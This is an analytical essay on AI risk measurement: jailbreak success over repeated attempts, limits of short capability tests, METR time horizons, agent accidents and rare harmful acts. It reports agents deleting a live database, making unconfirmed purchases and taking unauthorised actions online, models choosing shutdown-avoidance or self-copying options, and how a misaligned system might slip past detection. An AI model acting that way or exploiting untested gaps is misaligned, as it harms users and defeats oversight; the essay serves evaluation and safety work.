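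In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. In one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

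So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also more than a year old. The trial is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would do.

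Its most useful finding for choosing a measure is that the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the right ones about equally often. People with AI could get as many answers as they wanted, but many apparently couldn't tell which were right.

### Novices and experts

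A novice who can't spot errors gains little from extra attempts, much like someone using a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Suppose a project needs ten pieces of advice, and a model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. An expert who recognises a wrong answer and asks again will need about 14 questions. A novice who accepts every first answer will get all ten right only 2.8 percent of the time. If the mistakes show up only when the finished work fails, the novice will need about 35 complete runs on average, each of which might take months. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the novice may never succeed.

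The model's peak performance is what counts for the expert, while the novice needs reliability, meaning a right answer at every step. Harding and Sharadin draw a related distinction between what a model can do and what its users can do with it. The trial measured what users could do with the model.

Greater reliability therefore helps novices most. If the model in this example improves from 70 to 99 percent on each piece of advice, the expert saves about four questions. The novice's chance of getting everything right on the first run rises from 2.8 to 90 percent. A developer who looks only at pass@k would miss most of this increase in risk, because pass@k was already high.

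Developers already separate these two kinds of user. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives limited help with chemical and biological weapons to people who could not otherwise make them. It was less certain how much the model might speed up the work of experts. Anthropic was more worried about Claude Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced groups if someone removed its safeguards. Such groups can employ people who recognise bad advice, and state programmes face little risk from local police, so the argument that users can easily retry after a failure applies far better to them than to a lone amateur.

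AI could also do more than give advice. An agent that checks its own work, or that guides someone step by step and reacts to photographs of the results, would supply some of the judgment that a novice lacks. In the trial, 60 percent of the AI group uploaded images for the models to analyse. People who uploaded more images weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, but better models might change that.

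### Repeated requests and refusals

Most people reach the strongest models through a company's own service. If the model refuses a harmful request, the person can rephrase it and try again. If the model refuses each version independently with probability s, it refuses all k versions with probability s^k, which is the safeguard's pass^k. The attacker's pass@k, the chance that at least one version gets through, is 1 − s^k. A model's safety against persistent users therefore depends on how reliably it refuses.

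OpenAI tested Astra with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and every request had the average refusal rate, the chance that at least one of ten tries would succeed would be 59 percent for Astra and 99.5 percent for Sol. The true figure for Astra could be much lower or higher, because it may always refuse some kinds of jailbreak and never refuse others. Anyone who finds a jailbreak that works can also share it.

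Monitoring changes this calculation more than a slightly higher refusal rate would. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors more of their activity. If each request also carried a 10 percent chance that the company would shut the person out for good, their chance of ever getting past Astra would be 46 percent, however many times they were willing to try. People who run an open model on their own computers face no such risk, so d is zero for them at this stage.

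### What a failed test can rule out

Before release, developers and outside testers often check whether a model can do something dangerous. If it fails every time, they may conclude that it can't. How safe this conclusion is depends on the number of attempts.

The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is compatible with n failures, at the usual 95 percent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

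p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts in the test, all failures | Highest compatible p | Chance of success in 100 attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A model with a 3 percent chance of success per attempt will fail all ten attempts in a short test 74 percent of the time. Someone who makes 100 attempts with it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To be reasonably sure that an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 10 percent, a tester needs to make about thirty times as many attempts as the attacker will, and all of them must fail.

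Rare behaviour by AI agents poses the same problem for testers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. At that average rate, a tester who made only ten runs would have had a 43 percent chance of seeing no such action.

AISI's tests of about ten or twelve runs will therefore usually detect a common ability but can't reliably rule out a rare one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but even twelve failures would be compatible with a 22 percent chance of success per attempt. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

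The token limit on each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. AISI found that letting models use more tokens raised its estimates of what they could do, and it warns that low token budgets lead to underestimates. It discusses *cost per success*, a measure Irregular proposed, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is a sensible way to report a dangerous ability, because it combines the price of an attempt with the success rate and can be compared with what an attacker might spend. A system that costs $168 per attempt and succeeds 1 percent of the time has a cost per success of $16,800, which many criminal groups could afford. The measure is undefined when there are no successes, and it leaves out the consequences of getting caught.

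Official thresholds usually don't specify a success rate. OpenAI counts a model as Critical, its highest level of cyber risk, if it "can" either devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a high-level goal, or find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. Counting even an occasional success is reasonable for an ability this harmful, as Harding and Sharadin also allow. But under that standard, one success is enough to show that a model has reached the threshold, while a short run of failures is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

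Longer tests are expensive. At $168 each, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, while an attacker's 100 runs would cost less than $17,000. A model that almost never finishes a long task may still complete each stage fairly often, so testers can partly make up for the expense by recording how far each attempt gets and by testing the later stages separately, from a prepared starting point.

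## Which measure bears on AI systems acting on their own

A person who misuses an AI system can try many times and keep the attempt that works, but a company that gives a job to an AI agent and acts on whatever comes back relies on a single attempt. This is the usual reason for judging autonomy risk by reliability. The argument assumes that the work has many steps, that errors go uncorrected, and that nobody repeats the job and picks the best result. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37 percent of the time.

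People apply this argument to three very different dangers. An agent may cause an accident during assigned work, AI systems may take over so much of AI research that progress becomes too fast for people to respond, or an AI system may do something harmful that its operators never intended. The argument's assumptions fit accidents fairly well. They fit much of AI research badly, because researchers can run many experiments and keep the best one. For unintended harm, the right measure depends on whether the harm requires a long plan or a single act.

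### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can handle. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The *50 percent time horizon*, written T50, is the human time at which the curve reaches 50 percent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

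In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50 percent success rate on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A company that doesn't check the work would want a much higher success rate, so it needs to know how much shorter the tasks would have to be for models to reach that higher rate.

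The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

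Solving the formula for t gives the horizon for a success rate q:

t = T50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5).

The 80 percent horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about 0.015 of it. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, the formula predicts 8.7 hours at 80 percent and 23 minutes at 99 percent. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten, so the horizon at 99.9 percent would be a little over two minutes.

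Measured 80 percent horizons have been shorter than Ord's formula predicts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), found them to be 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, compared with about 3 times under the formula. For GPT-5, METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). At ratios of 4 to 6, a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80 percent horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours.

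Some of the gap may be measurement error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that errors in the human times probably lower the 80 percent horizons and raise the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. The horizons are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's older tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but hardly changes how fast they double.

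METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The figure that matters most for unsupervised work therefore has to be calculated from a formula.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, k:

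S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

If k is 1, this is the old formula. If k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. An agent with a low k does better on very long tasks than the constant rate predicts, but worse on short ones.

METR fits a different curve, 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β), where β sets the steepness. Applied to a horizon of 27 hours, the three formulas predict:

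| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of T50 | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |

The predictions differ by a factor of about 2 at 80 percent and about 17 at 99 percent. Ord reports a larger difference between the fitted curves, with Hamilton's giving a 99 percent horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

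Human time is also a doubtful scale for tasks this short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A prediction of 23 minutes falls inside that range, so a few minutes more or less means little difference in difficulty.

The falling failure rate may not describe what happens within any single task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of them and 10 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 25 percent on 10-hour tasks and 12.5 percent on 20-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, doubling their length would square the success rate, giving only 6 percent. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier tasks. Ord raised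 this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is quite general. Unless METR's curve is unusually steep, it is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Repeated attempts help test whether a system fails at a constant rate over the length of a task. If it does, completing a two-hour task four times without a failure is as hard as completing an eight-hour task of the same kind once. The task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. This holds even if some kinds of task are riskier per minute, provided that long and short tasks contain the same mixture of kinds. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for four successes was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary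 one. This means that attempts at the same task succeed or fail together more often than a constant rate would predict.

In the formula with k, that ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which would mean a rising failure rate. Zhao's reanalysis also finds evidence of a rising rate for several of the strongest models, and no sign of a falling rate for any. But the evidence for a rising rate isn't robust, because in the newer of METR's two data sets it disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people had actually been timed on.

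A rising rate could mean that mistakes pile up as an agent works, or that long tasks are harder from the start. Zhao ran experiments to test the second possibility. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to carry out a chain of simple sums, each using the previous result. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

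When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to the level for short tasks. This suggests that splitting long jobs into short ones may reduce errors, but someone has to know that each intermediate result is right. The test also used chains of sums, which are very different from real office work.

### Mistakes that agents repair

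Ord took the good fit of a constant failure rate as a hint that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. The inference is weak, because an agent can fix most of its mistakes and still fail at a constant rate. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 percent of steps but fixes nine errors out of ten. Its failure rate is still constant, at 0.1 percent per step, and it finishes a 100-step job 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent.

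A curve of success against task length therefore can't show how much agents correct their mistakes. Reading what agents do is more informative. Kwa and colleagues compared about 30 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with a similar number by a later model. The later model adapted much better after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback from their surroundings that something was wrong.

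Repair is of limited value because an agent has to notice its error and act on it. An agent that writes code sees an error message when the program crashes, but one that misreads a contract may get no signal at all. Even a clear signal isn't always enough. Some agents ran industrial analyses that their own results had just ruled out.

People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, about half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts 6 percent success at 12 hours, but more than 20 percent succeeded. One explanation is that people are better at correcting their mistakes. Another is that the data mixes people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern as mixing easy and hard tasks.

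### Accidents in delegated work

Rabanser and colleagues list some past accidents. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation.

A time horizon counts a destructive failure the same as a job left half done. Suppose one agent fails a tenth of its jobs, always by stopping to ask for help, while another fails one job in a hundred, always by deleting the customer's records. The second agent scores better on pass@1 and pass^k, but nobody should want it, because over 10,000 jobs it will destroy about 100 sets of records.

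For accidents, the most useful measure is how often damaging failures occur per job and how bad they are. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately from their overall reliability score. They argue that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't test for a failure rate anywhere near that low.

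In delegated work, someone often does select the good run. A programmer can run the tests, throw away a bad attempt and ask for another, so a coding agent with a 50 percent success rate may be usable. This depends on being able to undo what the agent did. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that combining several attempts is usually impractical for actions in the real world, because nobody can put the world back as it was. For example, an agent can make several attempts at drafting a payment, but not at sending it.

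A company that has learned which tasks the agent does reliably can also select tasks instead of runs. Among tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours, METR found that the agent always succeeded on roughly a third, never on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### AI research as a search

In much of AI research, people can tell at once whether an idea worked by measuring something, such as how fast a program runs or how well a small model scores after training. Someone can have agents try thousands of changes, measure each one and keep the improvements, losing little more than computing time on the failures.

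Suppose an AI agent proposes changes to a training process, and one in a hundred speeds up training by 1 percent while the rest do nothing or make things worse. The agent is unreliable by any measure, but 10,000 attempts will yield about 100 improvements, and if they all combine, training becomes 2.7 times as fast. Systems that fail nearly all the time can therefore still create a danger that comes from rapid progress in AI research, as long as measurements accurately identify which changes help.

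Scores usually contain some random error, so picking the highest one favours luck as well as quality. If the random error is as large as the real differences between versions, the winner will on average be only half as far above the rest as it appears. Researchers can correct for this by testing the best few again, which takes much less work than repeating the whole search.

Nothing similar works for a decision such as which line of research to follow for the next year, which is as hard to check as a business plan. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this kind of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. More attempts might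 have produced a good test design, but staff would have had to read through the bad ones to find it.

The evidence on progress so far fits this division. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These are the fields where developers can most easily train models by trial and error. The paper warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

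The main dispute is over how far this can go without good judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one company from the inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its conclusion as progress at about twice the earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and says AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't see what kind of work the models were doing.

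Doubling the speed of research doesn't require models with good judgement. If AI made half of all research work almost instantaneous and left the other half as it was, research would go twice as fast. Going ten times as fast would require speeding up at least nine tenths of the work, which presumably includes a good deal of judgement. But quick, small experiments can partly replace judgement, because a team that can test a hundred directions in a week has less need to guess the right one. Nobody gets a hundred attempts at a training run that takes months and most of a company's computers, so reliability matters again there.

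### Long plans and rare acts

Suppose an AI system has an aim that its operators didn't give it, and can achieve it only by completing 200 steps without a noticeable slip. If each step has a 1 percent chance of such a slip, the plan succeeds 13 percent of the time. People would catch the system six or seven times for every success, and would probably repair or withdraw it long before it succeeded. Reliability is therefore the right measure of the danger from a plan like this, as it is for crimes in which one detected failure ends the attempt.

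Higher reliability makes the plan more likely to work and gives people fewer warnings. If the chance of a slip falls to 0.1 percent per step, the plan succeeds 82 percent of the time, and people catch the system about once for every four or five successes. Anyone reassured by today's clumsy failures should expect fewer of them as systems become more reliable, whether or not the systems' aims improve.

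A single harmful act needs no such run of successes. If a system does something disastrous once in a million uses, the chance of at least one disaster in a million uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63 percent.

If an AI system acts harmfully once in a million uses, a billion uses a day would produce about a thousand harmful acts a day. The system would still count as 99.9999 percent reliable, and a test of 10,000 runs would miss the behaviour 99 times in 100. The relevant measure is pass@k, with the harmful act as the "success" and k as the total number of uses by everyone. Agents that few people would call unreliable can be dangerous just because so many copies of them are running.

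Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such acts from tests much smaller than real use. A model may give a harmful answer to one prompt in 1 percent of attempts and to another almost never, and the prompts with the highest rates carry much of the risk. So the researchers estimated the rate for each test prompt and used the ten highest to project how the highest rate would grow as the number of prompts increased.

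The projection assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest rate shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose this factor is a half:

| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm of the highest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably see nothing wrong. The projection is that among 100,000 prompts, one will bring out the behaviour more than a third of the time.

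Jones and colleagues tested the method on unintended behaviour by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions, such as telling it to act as a health or sales assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Using at most 1,000 sets of instructions, the method predicted the highest rate of choosing that option among 10,000 to 90,000 sets with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no tested instructions had made the model more likely than not to choose the harmful option, the error rose to 14 points, only a little better than the simpler method's 18.

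That is useful but limited evidence. A choice between two written options may not predict what an agent does with real tools. The researchers also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, whereas users of a released model keep finding new things to do with it. And a projection that holds over a hundredfold or thousandfold increase may not hold over the much larger increase from a thousand test prompts to billions of real ones.

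### Systematic and random failures

Harmful failures can come from chance or from a lasting tendency, and the difference matters. Hägele and colleagues asked which kind will dominate as tasks get longer. They split a model's error into squared bias, which measures how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its results differ between attempts. They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

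If a system passes a task with probability p and otherwise fails, its average squared error is 1 − p. This is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance between attempts, p(1 − p). Over many tasks, the variance's share of the total error equals the chance that a failed attempt will succeed when repeated. On the business tasks, that chance was 12 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 30 percent for Kimi-K3.

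Hägele and colleagues tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually running each model at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions tend to get longer answers, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were right about equally often. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

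From this, Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper predicts that advanced AI will fail more like an industrial plant having an accident than a schemer pursuing a fixed aim. Critics replied within weeks. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper measures only the share of error due to variance, not how capable or dangerous a system is. A model with tiny errors, nearly all of them due to variance, counts as highly incoherent. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models are at least as consistent as smaller ones. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* adds that the results could have an explanation unrelated to the models.

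In reply to the first critique, one of the paper's researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the work means for alignment. Another defended the main finding, that errors vary more on longer tasks, as extremely robust, and argued that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

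That defence fails for rare acts. Suppose a system carries out the same careful, harmful plan in one run out of a thousand and behaves perfectly in the rest. Its squared bias is 0.000001 and its variance is 0.000999, so 99.9 percent of its error counts as incoherent, even though its behaviour within the harmful run is coherent. The experiments measured only variation between runs, not confusion within a run.

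Later figures also suggest that most failures on some long tasks are systematic. If GPT-5 always fails a third of the tasks near its horizon and has mixed results on another third, then repeating a failed attempt at one of these tasks will succeed at most about 17 percent of the time. This doesn't contradict the trend that Hägele and colleagues found, since the share of failures that aren't systematic could still be rising with length from a low level. Nor does it show that models pursue wrong aims, since a model that can't do a task will fail it every time even if its aim is right.

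Random and repeatable failures call for different precautions. If a harmful act occurs at random, with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each run, a company can run the agent twice before anything takes effect and go ahead only if the results match. Both runs would contain the act about once in a million times. If particular instructions trigger the act every time, both runs will contain it, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.
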